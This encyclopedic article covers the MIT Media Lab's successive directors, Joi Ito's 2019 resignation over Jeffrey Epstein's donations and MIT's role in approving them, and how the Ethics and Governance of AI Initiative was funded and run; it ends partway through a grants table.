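# The Directors of the MIT Media Lab and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

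## Who has led the MIT Media Lab, and what does its director do?

The MIT Media Lab is a research laboratory in the School of Architecture and Planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nicholas Negroponte, an architect who worked on computer-aided design, and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, founded it in 1985. Its engineers, artists, designers and scientists build prototypes of new technologies and study how people live with them. Scratch, a programming language for children, and electronic ink both came out of the Lab. The Lab has its own graduate programme, Media Arts and Sciences. From 2017 to 2022, the Lab and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, were the two academic bases of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a philanthropic programme of about $26 million. Five directors led the Lab between 1985 and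 2025, and two people now divide the director's work.

### Origins and funding

Negroponte earned two architecture degrees at MIT in 1966 and joined the faculty. Two years later, according to MIT News in *Nicholas Negroponte co-founded MIT Media Laboratory in 1970s*, he set up the Architecture Machine Group, a laboratory and think tank that grew into the Media Lab. MIT has not always used the same founding date for the Lab. That title places it in the 1970s, when Negroponte and Wiesner, then MIT's president, were working towards the Lab, but most accounts now count from 1985, when it moved into its own building.

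Mackenzie White writes in *A home for responsible optimists* that the founders expected computers to become tools for making art, learning and communicating. They also took up artificial intelligence early, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, joined the faculty. Many critics at the time thought the subject radical. According to the encyclopedia entry *Negroponte, Nicholas*, the Lab got unexpected publicity as a result, which helped Negroponte raise more money from companies.

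Companies still pay for a good deal of the research, mostly through membership. Under the MIT Media Lab's 2026 membership terms, a company can attend two meetings a year, visit the research groups, recruit students and read research updates on a private website. It also gets a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to everything the Lab invents while the company is a member. Its competitors can buy the same access. A fuller tier lets a company place one employee in a research group.

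MIT reported that the Lab had a budget of about $78 million in the year to June 2020, about 12% less than the year before. Roughly 80 members, including Google, Cisco, Citigroup and ExxonMobil, supplied $23 million of that, or a little under $290,000 each on average. Sponsored projects, in which an outside body pays for a particular piece of research, brought in $18 million, and gifts another $18 million. In *Dava Newman*, a later profile of one of the directors, Eric Bender described the Lab as running largely on corporate funding. Members supplied less than a third of the 2020 budget, so whether that description fits depends on how much of the gift and project money also came from companies, which MIT's figures don't show.

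For most of the Lab's history, persuading companies to join and stay was the director's job. When MIT named Joi Ito director in 2011, Negroponte listed "fund raising resolve" among Ito's merits, as Xconomy reported in *Joi Ito Named to Take Over MIT Media Lab* (2011). In a blog post about his appointment that same day, which Xconomy quoted, Ito urged companies in his network that were not yet sponsors to visit and consider joining.

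Publicity is part of the same work. *The Lab Book*, a scholarly study of laboratories, describes a lab organised for profitability that also "sells itself as being dedicated to innovation". "Profitability" is an odd word for a university laboratory, but the remark about selling is fair. A director of the Media Lab had to sell the lab and represent it in public while also answering for its research and teaching.

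### The directors from 1985 to 2019

| Leader | Post | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Negroponte | Founding director | 1985 to 2000 |
| Walter Bender | Executive director | September 2000 to early 2006 |
| Frank Moss | Director | February 2006 to 2011 |
| Joi Ito | Director | 2011 to September 2019 |
| Committee chaired by Pattie Maes | Interim leadership | September 2019 to 2021 |
| Dava Newman | Director | July 2021 to mid-2025 |
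| Tod Machover | Faculty Director | Since July 2025 |
| Jessica Rosenworcel | Executive Director | Since September 2025 |

Negroponte set the pattern of the director as a public figure. He wrote a column for *Wired* from 1993 to 1998, published the bestseller *Being Digital* in 1995 and sat on the board of the electronics company Motorola. He also invested start-up money in more than 20 companies, including *Wired*. By 2000 the Lab had more than 170 sponsors worldwide, about twice its membership in 2020, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of supporters.

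In September 2000 Negroponte gave up the daily running of the Lab and took the new post of senior director, which he compared to a chairman's. He told sponsors in a letter that the title better reflected the time he was giving to "external and international relations and fund raising", MIT News reported in *Walter Bender will head Media Lab*. Bender became executive director, in charge of internal growth, research and relations with existing sponsors. This split between external and internal leadership came 25 years before the division of 2025.

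Walter Bender (apparently unrelated to the Eric Bender mentioned above) joined the Architecture Machine Group as a graduate student in 1978. He researched electronic publishing, and before his promotion he led the News in the Future consortium, a group of sponsors with an interest in the press. He was an insider who took over as the Lab was expanding abroad through a partnership that created Media Lab Europe in Dublin. MIT's announcement of his appointment does not mention his views on AI.

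Moss had a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT but had spent 25 years building companies, including Tivoli Systems, a software firm that merged with IBM in 1996, and Infinity Pharmaceuticals, which worked on cancer drugs. The double leadership ended when he arrived on 1 February 2006. Negroponte stepped down as chairman to run One Laptop per Child, a non-profit he had launched to make very cheap computers for schoolchildren, and Bender took leave from MIT to become the non-profit's president for software and content. Negroponte still agreed to help Moss with sponsors.

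MIT News wrote in *Moss appointed Media Lab director* that the new director would oversee the Lab's growth as it pursued new research, strengthened its ties with sponsors and improved its academic programmes. The announcement also described the Lab as ready to work on computers that could relate to people in more "human" terms. This is the nearest thing to a position on AI from the start of Moss's term, though the wording is the news office's rather than his.

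Two years into the job, Moss appointed two long-serving researchers, Hiroshi Ishii and Andrew Lippman, as associate directors. In MIT News' *MIT Media Lab announces two new associate directors*, he said he wanted "deeper collaboration with industry" so that the Lab's inventions would reach the real world. The Lab then had some 30 research groups and more than 400 projects. Moss left the directorship in 2011 and stayed on to head a group called New Media Medicine, according to *Frank Moss*, a profile by his publisher, Penguin Random House.

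MIT announced Ito as the next director on 25 April 2011. The Tech reported in *Joichi Ito named new Media Lab Director* (2011) that he was 44 and had no degree, having studied computer science at Tufts and physics at the University of Chicago without finishing either course. He had founded a Japanese internet company that became Digital Garage and invested early in more than 40 others, including Twitter, Flickr and Kickstarter. Digital Garage was still on the Lab's list of members in 2020. Ito also chaired Creative Commons, which writes free licences for sharing creative work, and was an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Center, MIT News noted. The centre, by then renamed Berkman Klein, later became the Media Lab's partner in the Initiative, through which Ito mainly pursued his work on AI ethics.

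Under Ito the director's public role grew. In the summer of 2016 the Lab held a symposium called Forbidden Research, whose speakers included Edward Snowden, who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency. In the closing session Ito announced a $250,000 award for disobedience. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, funded the award, and by the following May it had drawn 7,826 nominations, according to MIT's report for that year. The event was typical of the Media Lab in that the director brought together a donor's money, a provocative idea and showmanship suited to the press.

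### The interim committee and Dava Newman

Ito resigned on 7 September 2019, after the disclosure that he had accepted money for the Lab from the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. No acting director followed him. Three days later Hashim Sarkis, dean of the School of Architecture and Planning, put a committee of five in charge of the Lab, as MIT News reported in *Leadership transition announced for MIT Media Lab*. Pattie Maes, a professor at the Lab, chaired the committee and led the search for a director and a review of how the Lab governed itself. Deb Roy, another professor, ran operations and communications as executive director, which is why some accounts of the period name him as the Lab's head. Machover handled relations within the community. The other two members were Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, and Ramona Allen, its incoming vice president for human resources.

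Maes told the Lab in a letter, *Next steps for the Media Lab* (2019), that the committee would manage the Lab as well as start the search. The committee set up five working groups of faculty, staff and students to propose reforms, and the Lab admitted fewer students for a year. In October 2019, MIT halted most of the work of the Lab's Open Agriculture Initiative after journalists reported that its leader had exaggerated what its computer-controlled growing boxes could do. The project closed the following April.

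A year into the job, Maes described the power that Ito and his predecessors had held. She told MIT News in *MIT Media Lab charts a course for the future* that the Lab had grown quickly, but its structure had changed little in 35 years and still left much of the decision-making in the director's office. The reforms were meant to change that by keeping the executive committee after the emergency, so that the next director would have a body to consult and answer to. The Lab was also changing its funding rules with MIT's central fundraising office to vet donors more fully.

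MIT named Newman director on 22 December 2020, and she took office on 1 July 2021. She was a professor of astronautics with three MIT degrees, best known for designing close-fitting space suits, and had been deputy administrator of NASA, the US space agency, from 2015 to 2017. She was the first woman to direct the Lab. In an interview with The Tech, *Professor Dava Newman named new director of MIT Media Lab*, she described her first task as listening and said she expected to meet the member companies that July as the Lab's "cheerleader". So fundraising was still part of the director's job after the reforms.

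Newman was the first director since Ito to speak often about AI. She told Eric Bender that every group in the Lab was working on it in some form, and that researchers were collaborating on it with almost every member company. She said they learned what troubled each company and then adapted large AI models to its needs. "The AI has to be trusted and has to be responsible," she said, but she did not go on to explain who should judge whether a company's AI had met that standard.

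In April 2025 the MIT Media Lab (2025) announced that Newman would step down at the end of the academic year. It credited her with bringing organisational, cultural and financial stability and starting research programmes on women's health, climate and AI. The Lab was her employer, so this is not an independent assessment. Newman planned to return to her old department after a sabbatical, while continuing to lead sAIpien, a Lab programme on how people and AI can work together.

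### Two leaders since 2025

The April notice referred to Newman's successor as a "faculty director", a title the Lab had not used before. On 19 May Sarkis appointed Machover to the post, effective 1 July. In the letter, published by the MIT Media Lab (2025), Sarkis made him responsible for the integrity of the Lab's research and for supporting its faculty. Machover also chairs the executive committee and is the link between the Lab and the rest of MIT. He is a composer who joined the Lab in the year it opened. He leads a group called Opera of the Future and served on the 2019 interim committee.

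A separate executive director took on fundraising, communications and administration. In early August the Lab chose Rosenworcel for the post, and she started in mid-September. She is a lawyer by training and was the first woman confirmed to chair the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications. She arrived with a longer record on AI policy than any of the Lab's other leaders. At the FCC she worked on the use of cloned voices for fraud, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Jessica Rosenworcel*. One case from those years involved automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice to interfere in an election.

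The main change from the job MIT gave Moss in 2006 is that one person now courts donors and companies, and another is responsible for the integrity of the research. Previously, a director who badly wanted a gift could also decide whether it compromised the research. The roles are not fully separate, since Rosenworcel helps shape the Lab's strategy "in close collaboration" with Machover, according to the MIT Media Lab's announcement. Neither appointment notice includes a rule for resolving disagreements between them. Teaching has its own head, Joseph Paradiso, but that post existed before the director's job was divided, and Machover held it in 2019.

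The executive committee may also be a weaker check than it was. In 2020, two of its five members came from MIT's central administration. As of May 2026, the MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Leadership* listed only Machover, who chairs the committee, and Rosalind Picard as members. Both are professors at the Lab, though the list may be incomplete.

MIT did not explain in either announcement why it divided the post. The new structure fits the complaint Maes made in 2020 about power in the director's office, but it would fit equally well if MIT wanted to keep a composer it valued from spending his time on sponsors. The 2026 list includes both leaders, and *Jessica Rosenworcel*, an undated speaker profile from MIT Technology Review, also gives her title as executive director.

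### AI research under the present leaders

Much of the Lab's recent work on AI is about how the technology affects its users. The best-known example is a pair of studies on chatbots and their users' social and emotional lives. Researchers at the Lab and at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published them in early 2025, while Newman was still director. Heavy use was associated with more loneliness and less time spent with other people, according to summaries the Lab collected. Some press coverage reported that ChatGPT may make heavy users lonelier, but the correlation doesn't establish this, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Notably, OpenAI was helping to study the harms of its own product.

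Nataliya Kosmyna's research at the Lab on how AI tools affect thinking drew international coverage in the same year. Other researchers there looked at "grief tech", software that imitates a dead person for the bereaved, and warned that it may give people false memories as well as comfort.

The Lab has also hired in this direction, announcing two new professors in 2025. Karrie Karahalios, a graduate of the Lab who returned as a full professor, is known for algorithmic audits, in which researchers test a system from outside to find out how it treats different people. Pat Pataranutaporn studies how AI affects learning, wellbeing and creativity. Karahalios's work is closer to the governance questions that the Initiative took up, because an audit can show, without a company's cooperation, that its system is unfair.

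Rosenworcel's public work on AI has so far been mostly about its benefits. According to the MIT Media Lab's record of her activities, she promoted a women's health programme in 2026 that combines AI with sensors and wearable devices. That year the Lab also took its research to the World Economic Forum in Davos and was raising money through a campaign for its fortieth anniversary. Rosenworcel told White, "If technology is changing, we should wrestle with it," and said we should work out what good it can do.

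## Why did Joi Ito resign, and what have later disclosures added?

Ito resigned over his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution and to soliciting prostitution, and had served 13 months in jail. Ito met Epstein in 2013, courted him as a donor to the Media Lab for years afterwards, and also took his money for private investments. The fullest account is *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020), which MIT commissioned from the law firm Goodwin Procter. It remains the best source on who approved the gifts, but it is much weaker on gifts from other rich people that Epstein said he had arranged. Emails released in 2026 have supplied some of the missing detail.

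### August and September 2019

Federal authorities arrested Epstein for sex trafficking in July 2019, and he died in jail on 10 August. On the evening of 9 August, Ito told Ethan Zuckerman, who ran the Lab's Center for Civic Media, how deep the Lab's ties to Epstein went. Zuckerman wrote in *On me, and the Media Lab* (2019) that he told Ito the next day that he had decided to leave. His group worked on social justice, and he found it hard to do that work "with a straight face" in a place that had disguised its relationship with Epstein. In 2014, Ito had asked Zuckerman whether he wanted to meet Epstein. Zuckerman had refused and urged Ito not to meet him either.

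The public learned of the matter on 15 August, when Ito admitted in *My apology regarding Jeffrey Epstein* that he had allowed the Lab to receive money from Epstein's foundations and had accepted Epstein's investments in his own funds. He promised to return the investments and to raise as much for survivors of trafficking as the Lab had received in gifts. He gave no figures and did not mention that MIT had recorded the gifts as anonymous or that senior administrators had approved them.

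The Boston Globe reported Zuckerman's decision five days later, before he had meant to announce it. J. Nathan Matias, a visiting scholar who studied ways to protect women from online harassment, also left. In *Leaving the MIT Media Lab* (2019), he wrote that he could not do that work at the Lab "with integrity". On 22 August MIT's president, Rafael Reif, apologised for what he called a "mistake of judgment", according to Physics World's *MIT Media Lab boss quits over Jeffrey Epstein links*.

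By 27 August, prominent academics had signed a letter backing Ito, The Verge reported in *Professors rally behind MIT Media Lab director after Epstein funding scandal*. Hundreds of MIT faculty, students and alumni eventually signed a petition supporting him. Others at the Lab wanted him to leave, and Arwa Mboya, a first-year graduate student, publicly called for his resignation, according to the MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Statement on MIT, Media Lab And Epstein to Our Colleagues*.

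At a meeting of the whole Lab on 4 September, Negroponte defended Ito. The Daily Beast's *MIT Media Lab Founder* quotes him as saying, "If you wind back the clock, I would still say, 'Take it.'" WBUR (2019) reported that one person sobbed and another told Negroponte to shut up. The Daily Beast took him to mean that he would accept the money even knowing of the trafficking allegations. According to The Tech's *Media Lab Cofounder Nicholas Negroponte defends Joi Ito* (2019), he told The Boston Globe that he had meant on the facts known at the time, and that what was known by then would not justify taking it.

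That clarification is only partly convincing, because Negroponte knew about the conviction in 2013. Ito sent him Epstein's Wikipedia page that March. Negroponte replied that he knew Epstein well and would take money from Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister then accused of hiring underage prostitutes, "so why not Jeff".

Two days after the meeting, The New Yorker published an article by Ronan Farrow that drew on the account of Signe Swenson, a former fundraiser at the Lab. The Daily Beast's *MIT Media Lab Rocked by New Jeffrey Epstein Revelations* retells her account of objecting in vain to a visit by Epstein in 2015 and reports that she resigned in 2016. Farrow also had emails, including one in which Ito told a staff member to make sure a gift was recorded as anonymous. In another, Peter Cohen, the Lab's director of development, wrote, "Jeffrey money, needs to be anonymous."

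The next morning, 7 September, Reif ordered an investigation, and that afternoon Ito resigned, as Reif told MIT in his letter *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab* (2019). Ito also gave up his professorship and left the boards of the New York Times Company and the MacArthur Foundation. He had stayed on through three weeks of criticism for taking the money before Farrow added evidence that the Lab had hidden it.

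On 12 September, Reif disclosed that senior MIT administrators had known about the gifts and that he had signed a letter thanking Epstein for a donation in 2012, according to The Tech's *Goodwin Procter investigation discovers letter signed by President Reif* (2019).

### What Epstein gave

Goodwin Procter's lawyers held 73 interviews with 59 people and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and other documents. They also set up a hotline, which at least 40 people used. They wrote that MIT put no constraints on them, but there were gaps in what they could collect, especially private email accounts, text messages and deleted emails. The lawyers did not interview a former employee, apparently Swenson, who had talked to The New Yorker, because they would not accept her lawyer's conditions.

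The firm had represented MIT before. Roberto Braceras, one of the two lead investigators, had defended MIT in lawsuits over website accessibility, according to The Tech's *Goodwin Procter report says senior members of MIT's administration approved Epstein's donations*. A second firm, Paul Weiss, which had never worked for MIT, took part in the inquiry and agreed with the findings.

The lawyers traced ten gifts to MIT, worth $850,000 in all:

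| Date | Amount | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky, Media Lab |
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 in two gifts | Seth Lloyd, mechanical engineering |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Media Lab, at Ito's discretion |
| November 2013 to September 2014 | $300,000 in three gifts | Joscha Bach, Media Lab |
| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 in two gifts | Neri Oxman, Media Lab |
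| June 2017 | $125,000 | Seth Lloyd |

Nine of Epstein's ten donations to MIT, totaling $750,000, came after his conviction. The Media Lab received $525,000 of that money and Lloyd received $225,000. None of the ten donations was for the Initiative.

Epstein's investments with Ito were separate from his gifts to the Lab and exceeded them in total. He put $250,000 into a company set up to commercialise MIT technology and $1 million into a private fund that Ito managed. Press accounts usually put the total at $1.2 million. Lloyd also told the lawyers that he had received a personal gift of $60,000 from Epstein in 2005 or 2006 and deposited it in his own bank account without telling MIT.

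Some early reports gave a much larger figure. Axios' *MIT Media Lab director resigns over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein* (2019), for example, reported that Ito had accepted more than $8 million from Epstein. That total appears to include $2 million from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and $5.5 million from investor Leon Black. The New Yorker had reported that Epstein was credited with securing both sums.

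### How MIT approved the gifts

Epstein began by testing whether MIT would take his money. Other universities had turned him down after his conviction, and in 2012 he told Lloyd he would send two payments of $50,000 "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave MIT's staff the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's own. Epstein's name came out a week later, but the officer handling the gift knew nothing of his history. MIT's fundraising researchers found his criminal record that November and entered it in the donor database. They did not alert anyone senior, and the second payment went through.

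Linda Stone, a former member of the Media Lab's Advisory Council, introduced Ito to Epstein at a TED conference in February 2013. Ito asked Lab staff to look Epstein up, and within days one of them replied that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with". Ito consulted well-connected acquaintances and continued dealing with Epstein. In May, Epstein gave an unsolicited $100,000 for Ito to spend as he chose.

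That gift set off the only real debate MIT had on the question. On 13 June 2013 the official who recorded large gifts alerted Jeffrey Newton, the vice president for fundraising. Newton brought in Gregory Morgan, the general counsel, and Israel Ruiz, the treasurer. The first articles they received did not mention Epstein's conviction, but the same official then told all three that he had been jailed as a sex offender.

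Newton first meant to send the money back. On 21 June a Lab employee told Ito that this was "pretty close to a done deal". Ito wrote to Newton the same day, asking what would happen if Epstein wanted to make a much larger gift, and met him on 24 June. Newton recalled telling him that MIT would not take the money. According to Newton, Ito then suggested ways around this, including having Epstein swap donations with somebody else's foundation to conceal the money's source.

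Newton, Morgan and Ruiz agreed on a compromise: MIT would keep the $100,000 and accept more, provided that the gifts were anonymous, relatively small and unrestricted, and that Epstein did not publicise them. Newton told Ito on 26 June, and MIT changed its records to list Epstein's gifts since his conviction as anonymous. No one Braceras and colleagues interviewed could remember MIT listing any other donor as anonymous on its own initiative. MIT's own officers had therefore required some of the secrecy that led to Ito's resignation.

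The conditions were loose. In December 2014 Ruiz told Ito that anonymous gifts below $10 million would be acceptable. By 2017 Ruiz and Morgan put the limit at $5 million a year, but said they would be more comfortable with $1 million or $2 million. Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at a time, though Ito pitched him much bigger projects, including a $12 million fellowship programme. It is also hard to call the money for Bach unrestricted, since Epstein had introduced Bach to Ito and the Lab hired him largely because Epstein was covering much of the cost.

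Epstein advertised his support for MIT on his websites, and in 2014 his foundation claimed credit for two MIT projects he had not funded. MIT complained about the false claims, but the lawyers found no sign that anyone then reconsidered taking his money. When a Reuters reporter asked about the relationship in early 2015, the Lab denied the false claims without mentioning the real gifts.

The administrators who made the deal also failed to foresee that a donor would want to visit. Epstein came to campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017, mostly to the Media Lab and mostly at Ito's invitation. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone in the central administration knew about the visits. Some staff at the Lab called Epstein "Voldemort". In December 2017, after one of them objected to the visits, Ito wrote that she could have input "but she shouldn't be deciding". He stopped inviting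 Epstein to campus after that, however.

In February 2019, the Lab's staff began returning a $25,000 gift from Epstein before telling Ito. One of them pointed out to him that the Lab had just given its Disobedience Award to leaders of the #MeToo movement, and that taking the money would make it look hypocritical. Ito agreed to return the gift and apologised to Epstein.

How much Reif knew is less certain. Braceras and colleagues concluded that he did not know of the gifts when MIT accepted them and had no part in approving them. Yet he had written "Epstein – Joi Ito" on his agenda for a senior meeting in April 2015, and in August 2019 he emailed Ruiz that he remembered "the STM conversations", meaning his senior team's meetings. The lawyers decided that any such discussion must have been too brief to convey what Epstein had done, which is a generous reading, though nobody's memory contradicts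 it.

### What MIT changed

The lawyers found "collective and significant errors in judgment" but no breach of policy, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. A committee on gifts had considered drafts of one in 2012, 2013 and 2014, but according to Morgan, its members could never agree.

On 10 January 2020, the day the report came out, Reif put Lloyd on paid leave and had the provost and two vice presidents oversee an extra check on any large gift, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*. One committee was already working on principles for dealing with outside bodies, and another on how MIT solicits and accepts gifts. Reif also ordered better protection for whistleblowers, guidelines on dangerous visitors and a tightening of the donor database. MIT planned to give $850,000 to charities for survivors of sexual abuse.

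Individuals faced lighter consequences. Morgan and Newton had already retired. Ruiz had announced in December that he was leaving, and told The Tech that his departure was unrelated. Lloyd kept his tenured post. New England Public Media's *At MIT, Epstein Report Reopens Wounds* (2020) reports that MIT's governing board declared full confidence in Reif, though some on campus wanted new leaders. Five years later, the Lab addressed the problem most directly by making different people responsible for fundraising and research integrity.

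### The documents released in 2025 and 2026

A US House committee published some of Epstein's papers in November 2025, and the Department of Justice released about three million more pages on 30 January 2026. Being named in these files is not evidence of wrongdoing. Most of what they add about MIT as an institution concerns the gifts from Gates and Black.

In 2020, the lawyers had only partly resolved whether Epstein arranged the donations from Gates and Black. Gates's representatives told them that Epstein had nothing to do with Gates's $2 million donation, and they got no information from Black. They found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's own money. MIT went further in its official summary, saying the lawyers had found no evidence that Epstein arranged the donations.

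The emails suggest otherwise. In October 2014 Larry Cohen, an adviser to Gates, told Epstein that the letter to MIT was being prepared and that the money would be sent on 3 November, according to The Tech's *New emails show Epstein's ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates*. A few weeks later Epstein asked Cohen whether MIT had received the money.

Epstein was clearly the go-between with Black. In May 2015, Peter Cohen suggested that Ito have Epstein ask Black whether he wanted to remain anonymous. In October, Ito told Epstein that the first $1 million had arrived and he was waiting for the other $4 million. When MIT's administrators asked Ito the next month how to remind Black of his pledge, Ito forwarded the question to Epstein, who told him to send the reminder.

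None of this proves that the money was Epstein's, but Goodwin Procter could have found out more about its source in 2020. The firm's report does not discuss an email about Gates's gift, already quoted by Farrow, in which Peter Cohen wrote that the Lab would not mention "Jeffrey's name as the impetus for this gift". The lawyers also never spoke to Black's side. Braceras said he had been unable to reach Black's representatives, while Black's spokesperson said that nobody from the investigation had tried.

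Ito had told the lawyers that he knew of only one occasion when MIT students met Epstein, a session at the Lab in October 2015. But The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) reports that Stone recommended an undergraduate to Epstein in 2014 on behalf of herself and Ito, with Ito copied in, and that the student appears to have met Epstein several times from that year on. Ito may not have known about the meetings. The same article describes a 2014 trust in which Epstein named MIT as a last-resort beneficiary, to pay for student aid through a "Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund", the kind of public memorial that the anonymity rule was supposed to prevent.

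Reid Hoffman, who paid for the first Disobedience Award and later helped fund the Initiative, appears in both the 2020 report and the new files. He sat on the Lab's Advisory Council and met Epstein at the Lab with Ito in July 2013. Three years later, Ito asked Hoffman whether to let Epstein attend a conference where people might see him. The new files add a January 2014 email in which Epstein proposed a meeting with Gates about giving "at the billion dollar level". Ito replied enthusiastically and copied Hoffman. Neither account includes Hoffman's answers or describes him as having any part in approving the gifts.

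### Ito's statement of March 2026

Ito is now president of the Chiba Institute of Technology in Japan. After the January release he came under renewed criticism there, and in March he published a defence. Ito (2026) also announced that he would leave two advisory roles with the Japanese government at the end of that month, saying that one term was expiring and that he wanted to concentrate on the university.

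Ito's main claim is that MIT's senior leaders approved the donations. This is true of the three vice presidents, but it leaves out how the approval came about. Newton wanted to return the first gift until Ito pushed back. Ito had argued for taking the money partly on the grounds that Harvard took it. In November 2013, Stone told him that Harvard had refused to let a professor accept money from Epstein, and there is no evidence that Ito passed this on to anyone at MIT. The approval also did not cover Epstein's visits.

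Ito also denies Farrow's allegation that Epstein was a "disqualified" donor. In WGBH's *Members of the MIT Media Lab Referred to Jeffrey Epstein as Voldemort* (2019), Farrow inferred from this label that the central fundraising office must have been involved. The office was involved, but Farrow was probably wrong about the label. Goodwin Procter had forensic specialists examine the donor database and found that Epstein had never carried that code. In any case, the code marks donors who have become inactive or lost interest, and does not bar anyone from giving.

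Swenson has maintained that Epstein was listed as disqualified, and The New Yorker stood by its story in a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Former MIT Fundraising Staffer Claims Ronan Farrow's 'Botched' Epstein Reporting*. She may have been remembering a different warning, in the database from June 2013, that staff should not contact Epstein without going through Newton first. That warning described the situation as "sensitive".

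Ito's last claim is the weakest. He writes that the report confirmed he "had not violated any laws or policies", but he seems to be referring to a finding about MIT's senior team, which did not include him. The lawyers did conclude that accepting the gifts broke no policy, but only because MIT had no applicable policy. They also found that the senior team had not acted for personal gain, but made no such finding about Ito, who had $1.25 million of Epstein's money in his own ventures. Braceras did tell reporters that Epstein's investment in Ito's fund was not against MIT's policy at the time.

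## How was the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative set up, and what did it pay for?

The Initiative began as the Fund, which several foundations and wealthy donors announced on 10 January 2017. They named the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center as its anchor institutions. By the time the Initiative ended in 2022, it had given about $23 million to 39 grantees, with well over half going to the two anchors.

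### Why the funders acted

Much of the worry dated from 2016. A 2022 evaluation of the Initiative by Etulain, Barry and Horváth, of the consultancy Caribou Digital, lists the events of that year that formed its background. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported racial bias in COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. Such tools score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested, and judges consult the scores when deciding whom to jail before trial. A driver died in a car running on autopilot. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to recommend good practice in AI ethics.

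Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the funders, told the evaluators that the field in 2016 "hadn't taken shape at all". But Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, written for the launch, names five other efforts on AI and society, including the Partnership on AI. Knight justified adding another by arguing that two universities could bring in people whom "industry-driven" efforts might not.

The funders wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and faith leaders to help shape AI, so that engineers and companies would not do it alone. Omidyar Network (2017) promised a joint fellowship, research grants and public events. The Initiative's website later described it as a "hybrid research effort and philanthropic fund" serving fairness, human autonomy and justice. Almost any project on AI and society would fit that description. The anchors' proposal was a little more specific. They would build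 prototypes, do research, influence policy and technology, and teach.

### Ito's "extended intelligence"

At the launch, Ito's worry was a practical one, how to stop the machines we train from repeating and amplifying human biases. Ten months later, he published a much more sweeping work. *Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2017) attacked the idea of the Singularity, a point at which AI grows so fast that it overtakes humanity and makes everything people have done seem insignificant. Ito called this belief a religion and thought Silicon Valley was full of converts.

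In the version on his blog, *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, one of his objections is that an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one at first but later levels off. In nature, growth levels off because living things adapt to one another. But a curve can also level off far above human ability, so the argument does not rule out the outcome that believers in the Singularity expect.

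He calls companies "arguably an amortal super-intelligence" that already exists, because they can outlive the people who run them and are more than the sum of their parts. They pursue a single measure of success, money, and he compares them to cancer cells, which grow without regard to the body around them. He doubts that more computing power would fix problems such as climate change and poverty, which he blames partly on earlier attempts at control.

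Ito's alternative is "extended intelligence". He wants us to think about the whole system of people and machines, rather than about machines as our rivals. Designers are part of that system and cannot steer it from outside, so he asks them for "humility over control". Following the systems theorist Donella Meadows, he holds that changing a system's goals has more effect than changing its rules. He puts most of his hope in culture, especially young people's music and art.

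This was an odd view for someone helping to run a fund for the governance of AI, since governance is largely a matter of rules. The essay is little help to a legislator deciding whether courts may use a particular piece of software. But Ito published it as an open invitation to respond, and it inspired a book of essays by other writers, *Against Reduction*. He also retold it for *Wired* in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*.

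### Who supplied the money and who controlled it

Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, pledged $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, pledged $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, pledged $1 million each, bringing the total to $27 million. Etulain and colleagues put the total at $26 million. Their figures for Hoffman, Knight and Hewlett match the launch announcement, and they credit Omidyar's $10 million to Luminate, which his group founded. They do not list Pallotta or explain the difference.

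The Miami Foundation, which manages money for other charities, held and administered the Fund but did not choose the projects. At the launch, the three largest funders and the two anchors planned to form a board that would hand out the awards. Knight Foundation named eight people as principals. Four came from the anchors: Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi from the Media Lab, and Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain from the Berkman Klein Center. Only Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, came from neither an anchor nor a funder.

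A steering committee of 18 members, six of them with votes, began advising on grants in October 2017 and hired Tim Hwang as the Initiative's director. The largest commitments of the first year were already in place when the committee began work. The Berkman Klein Center's first grant agreement dates from 18 September. The first round of grants gave the anchors $5.9 million and seven other organisations $1.7 million, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*.

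The people in charge wanted to choose projects quickly and with little formal procedure, an approach Etulain and colleagues call a "Silicon Valley mindset". There was a case for this in a field changing by the month, but informal selection favours people the selectors already know. At first the Fund did not plan an open call. John Bracken of Knight told TechCrunch, in an article the MIT Media Lab republished as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*, that the first outside grantees were picked partly because they would complement the anchors' work.

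### Where the money went

| Kind of grant | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| AI and the News open call | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |

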